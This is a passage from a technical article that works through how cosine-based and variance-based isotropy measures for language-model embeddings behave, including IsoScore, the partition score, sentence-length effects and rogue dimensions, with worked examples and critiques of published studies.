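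GPT-2's result is odd in the other direction. Random words had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8. The adjusted score was close to 0 in most layers, so the unadjusted score was also about 0.6, well below the 0.8 expected of ten unrelated words. If the embeddings were equally long, a ten-word sentence would score 0.6 only if its words had an average pairwise cosine of 0.29, less than half the figure for random words.

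Ethayarajh concluded that words of the same sentence in GPT-2 are no more alike than random words. By this arithmetic, they would have to be much less alike than random words, unless their vectors have very unequal lengths. One very long token vector in each sentence would be enough to turn x̄ away from ū and lower the score.

A published score s is easy to correct if the sentence length n is known and the embeddings have similar norms. It converts to a mean pairwise cosine of (n·s² − 1)/(n − 1), which can be compared with the baseline. For the ten unrelated words, a score of 0.8 converts to 0.6, which equals the baseline. Averaging the pairwise cosines within the sentence from the start, as Chen and colleagues did, is simpler still.

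### Mean-centred isotropy and its ceiling

Let yᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ be the offset of token i from the sentence's mean, let vᵢ be that offset scaled to length 1, and let v̄ be the mean of the vᵢ. The derivation for mean cosine distance works for these vectors too:

mean-centred isotropy = n(1 − |v̄|²) / (n − 1)

The tokens' offsets from their mean always sum to zero. If the offsets all have the same length, v̄ is also zero, and the score reaches its maximum of n/(n − 1) however the tokens are arranged.

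Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that, for any set of n centred vectors, the average dot product between different vectors is −1/(n − 1) times their average squared length. If the lengths are equal, the average cosine between different vectors is exactly −1/(n − 1).

Abrahao used the result to correct an earlier version of the same paper. Late in training, the average vectors of an image classifier's K classes tend to settle into an arrangement called neural collapse, where every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1). Centring alone produces an average cosine near that value, which the earlier version had taken as evidence of a similar arrangement in language models. Abrahao now calls the average "an accounting identity".

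Rudman and colleagues point out that centring a whole layer brings the average cosine between random pairs of points close to 0, however the points are distributed. Centring each sentence has a similar effect on mean-centred isotropy.

Krishna Kumar's near-minimal centred cosines for vision transformers show that the offsets of an image's patches were nearly balanced, but they show little about how the patches were arranged.

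The score can fall below its ceiling only if the offsets have unequal lengths. For example, if three tokens have offsets (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the first offset is 41% longer than the other two. The pairwise distances are 1.707, 1.707 and 1, so the score is 1.471, only 2% below the ceiling of 1.5.

Unequal lengths don't always lower the score. The offsets (5, 0) and (−5, 0) are five times as long as (0, 1) and (0, −1), but each has an exact opposite, so the four unit vectors sum to zero and the score is 1.333, the maximum for four tokens.

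The score falls when the offsets from the mean are lopsided, with a few long ones on one side balancing many short ones on the other. Suppose seven tokens form two tight clumps, one of two tokens and one of five. The mean lies between the clumps, closer to the larger one, so pairs within a clump have a distance of 0 and the ten pairs that cross between clumps have a distance of 2. The score is 20/21, or 0.952, against a ceiling of 1.167. If one token is apart from a clump of six, the score falls to 0.571. But eight tokens in two clumps of four reach the ceiling for eight tokens, 1.143, even though they occupy only two points.

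Mean-centred isotropy therefore rewards balance around the mean, which is not the usual sense of isotropy. It can't detect the narrower cone that Trott and Rivière suspect in multilingual models, because centring removes the cone first. If the four worked tokens were a thousand times closer to their mean, at (10, 0.001, 0) and so on, their mean cosine distance would fall from 0.013 to about 0.00000001, but their mean-centred isotropy would stay at 1.333. A layer where a sentence's tokens had almost merged into one point could still get the top score.

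### Sentence length

The number of tokens can change the scores even when the tokens stay equally alike. The table covers sentences whose token embeddings have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of 0.5, and also lists the maximum possible mean-centred isotropy.

| Tokens | Mean cosine distance, no self-pairs | Mean cosine distance, with self-pairs | Intra-sentence similarity | Ceiling of mean-centred isotropy, no self-pairs | Ceiling, with self-pairs |
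|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1 |

The Stanford NLP Group advises leaving out self-pairs because they favour small groups. Two documents with a similarity of 0.2 would average 0.6 if each were also compared with itself. This advice is sound for mean cosine distance, but counting self-pairs is better for mean-centred isotropy because the maximum is then 1 at every length.

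Sentence length in tokens could account for most of the 0.02 gap in mean-centred isotropy between Trott and Rivière's multilingual and monolingual models. They estimate that the multilingual models used 0.23 more tokens for the ambiguous word and 0.43 more for the word that settles its meaning. Adding those 0.66 tokens to a seven-token sentence would lower the highest possible isotropy score by about 0.017, if the study's code leaves out pairs that match a token with itself.

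Two of their other findings are harder to explain by token count. The gap grew in later layers, even though a sentence has the same number of tokens in every layer. In the appendix, the multilingual models also looked less isotropic on both intra-sentence similarity and mean cosine distance. More tokens would make them look more isotropic, because extra tokens lower intra-sentence similarity and either raise mean cosine distance or leave it unchanged. The appendix is therefore better evidence for a narrower cone than the score in the main text.

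Longer texts also tend to score as more similar to each other when each text is represented by the mean of its token embeddings. In August 2026, Liu used the average cosine between Reddit comments represented this way to report that conservative users had begun to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT while progressive users had not. Liu withdrew the finding in November. When Liu cut the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10, their average cosine dropped from 0.968 to 0.904, a change eight times the size of the reported effect. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, and the apparent change after ChatGPT was the point where the shrinking levelled off. In a comparison of comments of similar length, using a different embedding model, the shift fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant.

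The shared-mean model in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* predicts the direction of this effect but overstates its size. It gives a cosine of 1/(1 + ρ/n) for two texts of n tokens each, where ρ is the average squared distance of a token from the shared mean, divided by the squared length of that mean. With ρ set to match Liu's 0.904 at ten words, the model predicts 0.993 at 150 words, but Liu measured 0.968. The model assumes that the words in a text are unrelated, but real comments differ in topic, and averaging more words does not remove that difference.

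The same paper tested earlier claims that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Across four models, the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in how close other languages appeared to Python. This shows that the measure depends heavily on length. The paper's explanation that Python looks close to other languages because its programs take fewer tokens is weaker, since the paper's own formula gives shorter texts lower cosines, which would make Python look further away.

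*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) recommends comparing texts only within bands of similar length and treating centring as a step that needs its own checks. It prefers the squared distance of each text from its group's mean, or the trace of the group's covariance matrix (the sum of the variances). Subtracting a common mean leaves both unchanged. The trace would reflect the thousandfold shrinkage that mean-centred isotropy misses, but it doesn't show how many dimensions the variance comes from.

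### A line and a plane with the same scores

The four tokens in the worked example lie at the corners of a square around their mean, so they spread over a plane. A second sentence, with two tokens at (10, 1, 0) and two at (10, −1, 0), occupies only two points, so its tokens lie on a line.

| | Square | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distances before centring | 2/101 for two pairs, 1/101 for four | 0 for two pairs, 2/101 for four |
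| Mean cosine distance | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Intra-sentence similarity | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Cosine distances after centring | 2 for two pairs, 1 for four | 0 for two pairs, 2 for four |
| Mean-centred isotropy | 1.333 | 1.333 |

The two sentences get the same score on each of the three measures. Both have the same |ū|, which fixes mean cosine distance and intra-sentence similarity. Both also have offsets of equal length, which puts mean-centred isotropy at its maximum. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the offsets of a 20-token sentence could lie along one line or spread over 19 dimensions without changing any of the scores. IsoScore, a variance-based measure from Rudman and colleagues, separates the two sentences, giving 0 for the line and a higher value for the square.

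The individual cosines contain the missing information, and averaging discards it. Abrahao recommends looking at how much the pairwise cosines vary, since centring fixes only their mean. After centring, their standard deviation is 0.47 for the square and 0.94 for the line. It would be 0 for four tokens at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which fill three dimensions evenly. A study that already computes mean-centred isotropy could report this standard deviation with almost no extra computation.

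The last table shows how various changes to a sentence's embeddings affect the measures. The entries hold for embeddings of roughly equal length with offsets at right angles to the mean, as in the worked examples, and exclude self-pairs except where noted.

| Change | Mean cosine distance | Intra-sentence similarity | Mean-centred isotropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared mean grows longer | Falls | Rises | Unchanged |
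| All offsets shrink by the same factor | Falls | Rises | Unchanged |
| One token's vector grows longer in its own direction | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| A few long offsets come to balance many short ones, with the same total variance | About the same | About the same | Falls |
| More tokens with the same average cosine | Unchanged | Falls | Ceiling falls towards 1 |
| More tokens with the same average cosine, self-pairs counted | Rises | Falls | Ceiling stays at 1 |
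| The offsets keep their lengths and balance but occupy fewer dimensions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| All vectors rotate together or grow by the same factor | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

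## What do measures based on variance show that cosine measures miss?

Layers of real models can have identical cosine scores even when their embeddings are arranged very differently, just as four tokens in a square and four on a line can. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs of embeddings in a layer of OPT-6.7B, a mostly English model, and in a layer of Qwen3-8B, a multilingual one. In the Qwen3 layer, two principal axes held 98% of the variance, while in the OPT layer it took 3,477 axes to reach the same share. Only a measure of the embedding cloud's shape around its mean can detect that difference, and IsoScore is the best known of these.

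### IsoScore step by step

Rudman and colleagues built IsoScore to measure how evenly the variance of a point cloud is spread over the d dimensions of its space. The numbers below are for a two-dimensional cloud with variance 3 along one axis and 1 along the other.

1. Rotate the cloud so that its principal axes line up with the coordinate axes.
2. List the variance along each axis: (3, 1).
3. Rescale the list to length √d, the length of a list of d ones: (1.342, 0.447).
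4. Measure the distance from the rescaled list to the list of ones and divide it by √(2(d − √d)), the largest value it can take. The result is the isotropy defect, δ: 0.600.
5. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions in use, k = (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d: 1.6.
6. Compute (k − 1)/(d − 1), so that one dimension scores 0 and all d dimensions score 1: 0.6.

Most of this arithmetic cancels. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal axes, and let PR be their participation ratio:

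PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The rescaled list and the list of ones both have squared length d, so the squared distance between them is 2d minus twice the sum of the rescaled variances. That sum equals √(d·PR), which gives

δ² = (d − √(d·PR)) / (d − √d)

Substituting this into step 5 gives k = PR, so

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

For variances 3 and 1, PR is 4²/(3² + 1²) = 1.6. Rudman and colleagues report 1.6105 for this case because they drew random points, whose variances differ slightly from 3 and 1.

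Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the participation ratio as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue would raise the matrix's rank by one but hardly change the participation ratio.

The short formula also makes the rotation in step 1 unnecessary, because both sums can be computed directly from the covariance matrix. The λs add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all its entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), PR is 4/3.28, or 1.22, and IsoScore is 0.22. Rudman and colleagues obtained 0.216 from sampled points.

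The four tokens in a square have variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in three-dimensional space, so their PR is 2 and their IsoScore is 0.5. The four tokens on a line have a PR of 1 and an IsoScore of 0. In a space of 768 dimensions, the square's IsoScore would be only 0.0013, because IsoScore measures the number of dimensions in use relative to the number available.

IsoScore gives the two clouds different scores because it depends on squared cosines. If n offsets from the mean have equal length, PR is 1 divided by the average squared cosine over all n² ordered pairs, including each offset paired with itself. In the square, the squared cosine is 1 for 8 of the 16 pairs and 0 for the other 8, so the average is 0.5 and PR is 2. On the line, every squared cosine is 1, so PR is 1. Mean-centred isotropy averages the same cosines without squaring them, so cosines of −1 between opposite tokens cancel cosines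 of +1 between tokens in the same place.

### Six tests

Rudman and colleagues derived six properties from the definition of variance isotropy and tested IsoScore against four other measures: the partition score, the estimated intrinsic dimension divided by d, the share of variance on the first few principal axes, and a cosine score equal to 1 minus the absolute value of the average random cosine. A cosine score of 0.99 in their paper therefore means an average cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, whereas in Ethayarajh's it would mean that nearly all vectors point the same way.

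| Property | Test cloud | Measures that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The mean has no effect | Round ball in 10 dimensions, each coordinate of the mean raised from 0 to 20 | IsoScore, intrinsic dimension, variance share |
| Scale has no effect | Round ball in 5 dimensions, variance raised from 1 to 25 | IsoScore, intrinsic dimension, variance share |
| The score falls as one variance grows | 10 dimensions, one variance raised from 1 to 75 | IsoScore, partition score |
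| Rotation has no effect | Stretched cloud in 2 dimensions, turned by 120° and 240° | IsoScore, cosine, intrinsic dimension, variance share |
| The score rises in proportion to the dimensions in use | Equal variance in 1 to 25 of 25 dimensions | IsoScore |
| The score reflects the whole cloud | 1,000 points on a line through a ball of up to 150,000 points | IsoScore, partition score, intrinsic dimension |

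The result of the scale test depends on the ball's mean, which is set to 3 in every coordinate in the appendix. By the formula for a ball away from the origin, the average cosine then falls from 0.9 to 0.26 as the variance grows from 1 to 25. With a mean of zero it would have stayed at 0, so the cosine score failed this test because of the mean, not the scale.

In the last test, a good score should reach 0.5 when the line and the ball have equal numbers of points. The short formula gives 0.5 if both have the same centre and the line's variance is three times the ball's variance per axis. With equal variances, IsoScore would be 0.83. IsoScore reflects the whole cloud, but the mix of points at which it crosses 0.5 depends on the line's length.

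The tests are strong evidence that IsoScore measures variance isotropy. They can't show whether a measure should ignore the mean, because Rudman and colleagues define isotropy in a way that ignores it.

### The partition score

The partition score is the ratio of the smallest to the largest value of Arora and colleagues' sum Z(c) = Σ exp(c·x) over all unit vectors c. In *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), they prove that for n random isotropic vectors, Z(c) averages at least n and its variance is at most proportional to n. Its relative fluctuations therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, so a large isotropic vocabulary should score close to 1.

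Mu and Viswanath evaluate Z only at the d eigenvectors of VᵀV, where each row of V is an embedding, because checking every unit vector is impossible. With this approximation, subtracting the mean and deleting the top directions raised word2vec's isotropy score from 0.7 to 0.95 and GloVe's from 0.065 to 0.6. *SemPA* (2026) still uses the approximation for sentence embeddings. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) adds a second score, the standard deviation of Z over the eigenvectors divided by the mean of Z over them, which is 0 for isotropic embeddings.

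The approximation can be far off because it evaluates Z at each eigenvector but not at its opposite. If all embeddings equal one shared vector of length 3, Z is largest along that vector and smallest in the opposite direction, so the true score is e⁻⁶, or 0.0025. The eigenvectors include only one of those two directions, so the approximation gives e⁻³, or 0.05.

The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, yet it can change the score. For example, the eigenvectors for the points (2, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are the coordinate axes. The score is 0.60 if the software returns the first eigenvector as (1, 0), and 0.80 if it returns (−1, 0).

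Rudman and colleagues also object that the partition score is close to 1 for any centred data and that it changes under rotation. Neither objection holds in general. The stretched cloud in their rotation test had a mean of zero but a partition score of 0.445, close to the e^(−0.8) expected for normally distributed points with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. They report a score of about 0.67 after rotation, although the eigenvectors should rotate with the cloud and leave the score unchanged. Reading the eigenvector matrix by rows instead of columns, an easy programming mistake, gives 0.67 for this cloud, so the change probably comes from an error in the code.

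Their objections about the mean and the scale do hold, because a shared vector lowers the score and shrinking all the vectors raises it.

### Counting dimensions in other ways

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) measure anisotropy as the share of variance along the first principal axis after centring, averaged over batches of at least 4,096 embeddings. The share is 1 for a line and 1/d for a round ball in d dimensions, so a higher value means a less isotropic cloud. The share doesn't depend on how the remaining variance is spread across the other axes.

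Effective rank uses all the variances. It is e raised to the entropy −Σ p log p, where each p is one variance's share of the total. D equal variances give an effective rank of D. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses this version alongside the participation ratio. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) instead takes the shares from the singular values of the data matrix, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. This version gives a higher effective rank because the square root shrinks the gap between large and small variances. Both papers cite the same 2007 source for the formula.

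The table shows how the measures treat three clouds in 768 dimensions.

| Measure | Equal variance on all 768 axes | Half the variance on one axis, the rest spread evenly over 767 | Half the variance on each of two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the first axis | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Participation ratio | 768 | 4.0 | 2 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Effective rank from variances | 768 | 55 | 2 |
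| Effective rank from singular values | 768 | 708 | 2 |
| Axes needed for 98% of the variance | 753 | 738 | 2 |

For the middle cloud, the estimated number of dimensions ranges from 4 to 738. All of these estimates are valid, but they differ because squaring the variances gives the largest one great weight, while entropy gives more weight to the small ones. One very strong axis can bring IsoScore near 0 on its own, so a score near 0 doesn't show that a layer uses only a few dimensions.

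Centring also affects measures based on variance. RankMe, a popular form of effective rank, uses the singular values of the uncentred matrix. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) shows that the uncentred version includes an extra term for the mean vector, and reports both versions wherever they differ materially. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) computes RankMe on the raw matrix, but computes covariance effective rank after centring and scaling every coordinate to the same variance. Two reported "ranks" for the same layer can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

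Papers use the name IsoScore for different measures. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the variance shares and equal shares, which equals log(d / effective rank). This is 0 for an isotropic cloud and log d for a line, so it rises with anisotropy, whereas the published IsoScore falls.

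Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of directions in which one can move locally while staying within the cloud. Razzhigaev and colleagues estimate it with TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are locally uniform in D dimensions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−D). For μ = 2, that probability is one half on a curve, one quarter on a surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The estimate is the D that best fits the observed distance ratios.

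Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but their participation ratio is 2 because the circle spans a plane. An elliptical cloud of points with 75 times more variance along one axis than the other still has an intrinsic dimension of 2, so intrinsic dimension failed the test in which one variance grows. Chun and colleagues also found that TwoNN considerably overestimates the dimension of noisy data.

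### How many tokens does a variance measure need?

Ten token embeddings span at most nine dimensions after centring, so their participation ratio can't exceed 9. In a model with 768 dimensions, this limits their IsoScore to 8/767, or about 0.01, however well the model spreads them out. For seven tokens the limit is 0.0065. An IsoScore computed for each short sentence, the unit Trott and Rivière use, would therefore mostly reflect the number of tokens. Dividing the participation ratio by n − 1, its largest possible value for n tokens, would be more informative, though still noisy.

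The problem doesn't vanish once points outnumber dimensions. In the formula with squared cosines, each of the n self-pairs contributes 1, which adds about 1/n to the average. So

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/n

Chun and colleagues derive a more general version with an extra term for the number of neurons recorded, because brain recordings capture only some of the neurons. That term drops out for a language model, where every coordinate is available.

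Meyer and Buys compute IsoScore from 5,000 token embeddings per layer. With that sample size, the formula gives a perfectly round cloud in 768 dimensions a measured participation ratio of about 666 and an IsoScore of 0.87 instead of 1. A layer with a true participation ratio of 50 would come out at 49.5, so the bias matters little when a few axes hold most of the variance.

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) tested how plain IsoScore behaves on small samples. The test used 250,000 points drawn from a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 on four axes and 1 on all the others. The true score was 0.86, but samples with not many more points than dimensions scored well below it. The formula above predicts about 0.44 for 700 points.

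Their remedy, IsoScore*, adds information from a larger sample through a technique called shrinkage. It computes the score from a weighted average of two covariance matrices:

Σ = (1 − ζ) × covariance of the small sample + ζ × covariance of the large sample

This is the version in Rudman and Eickhoff's pseudocode. A formula in their text swaps the two weights, but the pseudocode must be the intended version, since they also state that ζ = 0 means no shrinkage. With 75,000 points in the large sample, they found that shrinkage drastically improved the estimates even for 700 points. By the same arithmetic as before, a ζ of 0.2 would raise the expected score from 0.44 to 0.54, and a ζ of 0.8 would raise it to 0.83. At 0.8, however, most of the covariance comes from the large sample, so the score reflects the layer more than the 700 points. That suits their aim of a stable penalty for training,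 but it wouldn't help anyone compare sentences.

Chun and colleagues correct the participation ratio without a second sample by leaving out every term in which the same point or the same coordinate occurs twice, much as self-pairs are left out of an average cosine. On artificial data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

They also applied it to Llama 3, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, although it rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. Comparing layers at one sample size is therefore safer than comparing absolute values from different papers.

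If each point is an average over many contexts, there is a bias in the other direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that noise in these averages adds about the same variance to every axis, which makes the cloud look rounder than it is. The noise depends on how much a token's vector varies with context, and this variance differed by a factor of 700 between training runs in the study. The paper recommends splitting the contexts into halves and using the covariance between the halves, in which the independent noise cancels.

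Average cosines need far less data than measures based on variance. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so an average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Rudman and colleagues found lower average cosines than earlier studies and suggest that those studies' figures were noisy because they sampled only 1,000 pairs, but an error of about 0.03 could explain only a small discrepancy.

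### Measuring spread

In *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces*, Marbut, McKinney-Bock and Wheeler (2022) tested existing measures on seven artificial point clouds in 2 to 100 dimensions. Three were spherical (a shell, two nested shells and a filled ball), one was a cone and three were made of clusters. They expected a good measure to rate the spherical clouds as well-spread, the cone as slightly less so and the clusters as poorly spread.

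In 100 dimensions, the average cosine was 0.0007 for both the ball and the symmetric clusters, because the clusters lay in mirrored pairs around the origin. For the cone it was 0.51. The partition score was nearly the same for the ball (0.999) and the cone (0.994). It also indicated that the shifted clusters were better spread than the symmetric ones in 2 dimensions but worse in 100, and it varied greatly with the random seed.

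Marbut and colleagues proposed six alternatives and recommended two. One of these, eigenvalue early enrichment, adds up the variances from largest to smallest and measures how far the running total rises above the straight line that equal variances would give. It is 0 for an isotropic cloud and close to 1 for a line in many dimensions, and is the same calculation as the Gini coefficient of income inequality. In 100 dimensions it was 0.035 for the ball, 0.046 for the cone and 0.54 for the symmetric clusters.

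Their other choice, the Vasicek ratio mean squared error, estimates the entropy of the points' distribution along each principal axis from the gaps between sorted points, then compares it with the entropy of a normal distribution. It can distinguish clouds with identical covariance matrices, such as a shell and a ball, which no function of the variances can do. In 2 dimensions it gave 0.19 for the shell and 0.01 for the ball. In 100 dimensions, where nearly all of a ball's points lie close to its surface, the two scores were almost equal. A ratio of entropies also changes if all vectors grow by the same factor, so the measure would fail Rudman and colleagues' scale test.

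The clusters scored poorly largely because they had so few random centres. The symmetric clusters had 100 random centres and their mirror images, and 100 random points in 100 dimensions have very uneven variances by chance. Random matrix theory predicts an early enrichment of about 0.54 for them, which is what Marbut and colleagues measured. With many more random centres, the clusters would have scored close to 0. Both recommended measures did, however, respond smoothly to real data. As Marbut and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to word2vec's vectors, early enrichment fell from 0.41 to 0.04. The average cosine and the partition score also moved steadily towards isotropy.

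### When the mean matters

Similarity search usually ranks items by the raw cosine, and a shared mean can change the ranking. Suppose a query lies at (0, 1) and two documents at (0, 4) and (1, 1). The first document ranks higher, with a cosine of 1 against 0.71. Adding 10 to every first coordinate moves the query to (10, 1) and the documents to (10, 4) and (11, 1), and the second document then ranks higher. The shift doesn't change the covariance matrix or IsoScore.

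Trott and Rivière also use raw cosines to test language models. They compare human ratings of how related a word's meanings are in two sentences with the cosine distance between the word's two embeddings. The shared mean affects all of these distances, so an isotropy measure that ignores the mean would leave out something that could influence the result they want to explain.

Some interpretability tools already subtract the mean. One of the four tools in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, average neuron-wise correlation, compares how each coordinate varies across translated sentences, and a correlation subtracts the coordinate's mean. Interlingual local overlap, another of the four, finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine and counts how many belong to other languages. A shared mean could distort this measure,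 but subtracting the layer's mean changed its scores by only 0.003 on average across 21 models.

The paper attributes the narrow range of scores from a third tool, centred kernel alignment, to the direction all the embeddings share. But the standard version subtracts the mean first, so a few axes with very large variance are a more likely cause.

The fourth tool failed on Qwen3-8B because nearly all the variance lay along two axes, which only a variance measure would reveal. The tool keeps the principal axes that hold 98% of the variance, fits a cluster to each language and counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. A simple classifier could not tell the languages apart using the two axes kept, although it identified them with 96% to 99% accuracy from the discarded axes. The tool therefore reported extensive sharing between languages that were still distinct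 in the full vectors. The average cosine of 0.99 could not have identified this problem, since OPT-6.7B had the same average cosine and kept thousands of axes.

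## Why can one shared direction, a few dimensions or one token decide the score?

A cosine is a sum over hundreds of coordinates, and a layer's score is an average over many tokens, so one very large value can outweigh all the others in either. That value may come from a long vector shared by every embedding, a coordinate with far larger numbers than the rest, or a single token whose vector is hundreds of times longer than its neighbours'. Real models have all three, often in the same layer, and they affect the measures very differently.

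### A shift common to all embeddings

Adding the same long vector to every embedding raises their average cosine similarity. In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) attributed much of the apparent anisotropy of transformers to such a shared vector. They subtracted the mean vector from the embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, measured isotropy with the partition score, and concluded that centring had restored it.

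Contrary to Rudman and colleagues' objection, centring doesn't always bring the partition score close to 1, so their argument doesn't show that the improvement was inevitable. For normally distributed points centred on the origin, the score is about e^(−(λmax − λmin)/2), where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest variances along the principal axes. This is close to 1 only if the variances are nearly equal or all small.

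Rajaee and Pilehvar's figures for BERT help separate the effect of the shift from that of the variance. Before centring, BERT scored 0.00005, which a shared vector of length 10 would be enough to produce, since e⁻¹⁰ is 0.000045. Subtracting the mean of the whole set raised the score to 0.010, still far below 1. If the points were normally distributed, that score would mean that the largest variance exceeds the smallest by about 9. Centring removed the shift, as Biś and colleagues said, but left the unequal variances, as Rudman and colleagues would expect.

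Current models have such a shift even in their input tables, before any layer has run. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found mostly positive cosines between input vectors in almost all the models it covered, and none near −1. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examined the input tables of six models and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about 60 times more anisotropic than the next most anisotropic. Shravan subtracts the mean before computing any cosine.

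The shift can involve only a few coordinates. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that when a few coordinates reach extreme values, the mean vector concentrates on them.

### Rogue dimensions

A rogue dimension is a single coordinate with a mean far from zero or a very large variance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

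contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

Each coordinate's share of the average cosine was calculated by averaging its term in the cosine sum over 500,000 random pairs of token embeddings from Wikipedia text, then dividing by the average cosine. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.13%.

They also tested which coordinates make one pair more similar than another. They deleted the top one or three coordinates, recomputed the cosines of the same pairs, and correlated the new values with the old. The r² in the table is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

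| Layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top coordinate | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.308 | 0.307 |
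| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one coordinate accounts for at least 99% of the average cosine. In the model's last layer, the top coordinate has a mean of 180. The other 767 have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so together they form a vector of length about 21.

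The two halves of the table measure different things. A coordinate with a large but constant value raises every cosine without changing which pairs are most alike. The top coordinate in layer 11 of GPT-2 is roughly like this. It contributes over a quarter of the average cosine, but removing it leaves an r² of 0.967. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one coordinate leaves an r² of 0.046, so similarity in the full space is almost unrelated to similarity in the other 767 dimensions.

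(The paper also reports r² without the top five coordinates. Those figures equal the figures for three in every layer of every transformer, though not for word2vec or GloVe, which looks like an error in the table.)

Timkey and van Schijndel seem to overstate their case when they conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few outlying dimensions and not a global property of the space. After they removed five dimensions, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer, which they call relatively isotropic, but an isotropic layer of this size would have an average of almost exactly 0.

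How the score splits across coordinates also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole space would leave every cosine unchanged but could spread the rogue coordinate's contribution over all 768 axes. The narrow cone would remain, but no rogue dimension would explain it. The experiment does show that the cone lies along a few coordinate axes, which makes it easy to find and remove.

In some models, vectors point in similar directions, but a few outlying dimensions explain little of that similarity. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) repeated the analysis on sentence vectors, computed by averaging each sentence's token embeddings. In the last layer of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, random sentences had an average cosine of 0.99, and coordinate 588 contributed 0.89 of it. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, the average was 0.61,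 but the seven outlying coordinates together contributed only about 0.10. The paper therefore treats outlying dimensions as one form of anisotropy among others.

Newer models have rogue dimensions too. Adler and colleagues found a handful of dimensions at 10 to 100 times the median in every transformer they examined, including Gemma-2 and Qwen-3-14B. Pinning these dimensions raised the centred cosine between their predictions and the true averages in Qwen-3-14B's last layer from 0.72 to 0.82, so rogue dimensions can distort a cosine even after centring.

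*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports milder figures. After centring, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. The paper calls this moderate, but a 9% share is enough to keep isotropy scores low. It caps the participation ratio at 1/0.09², or about 123, which caps IsoScore at 0.03 in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

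### Do rogue dimensions matter to the model?

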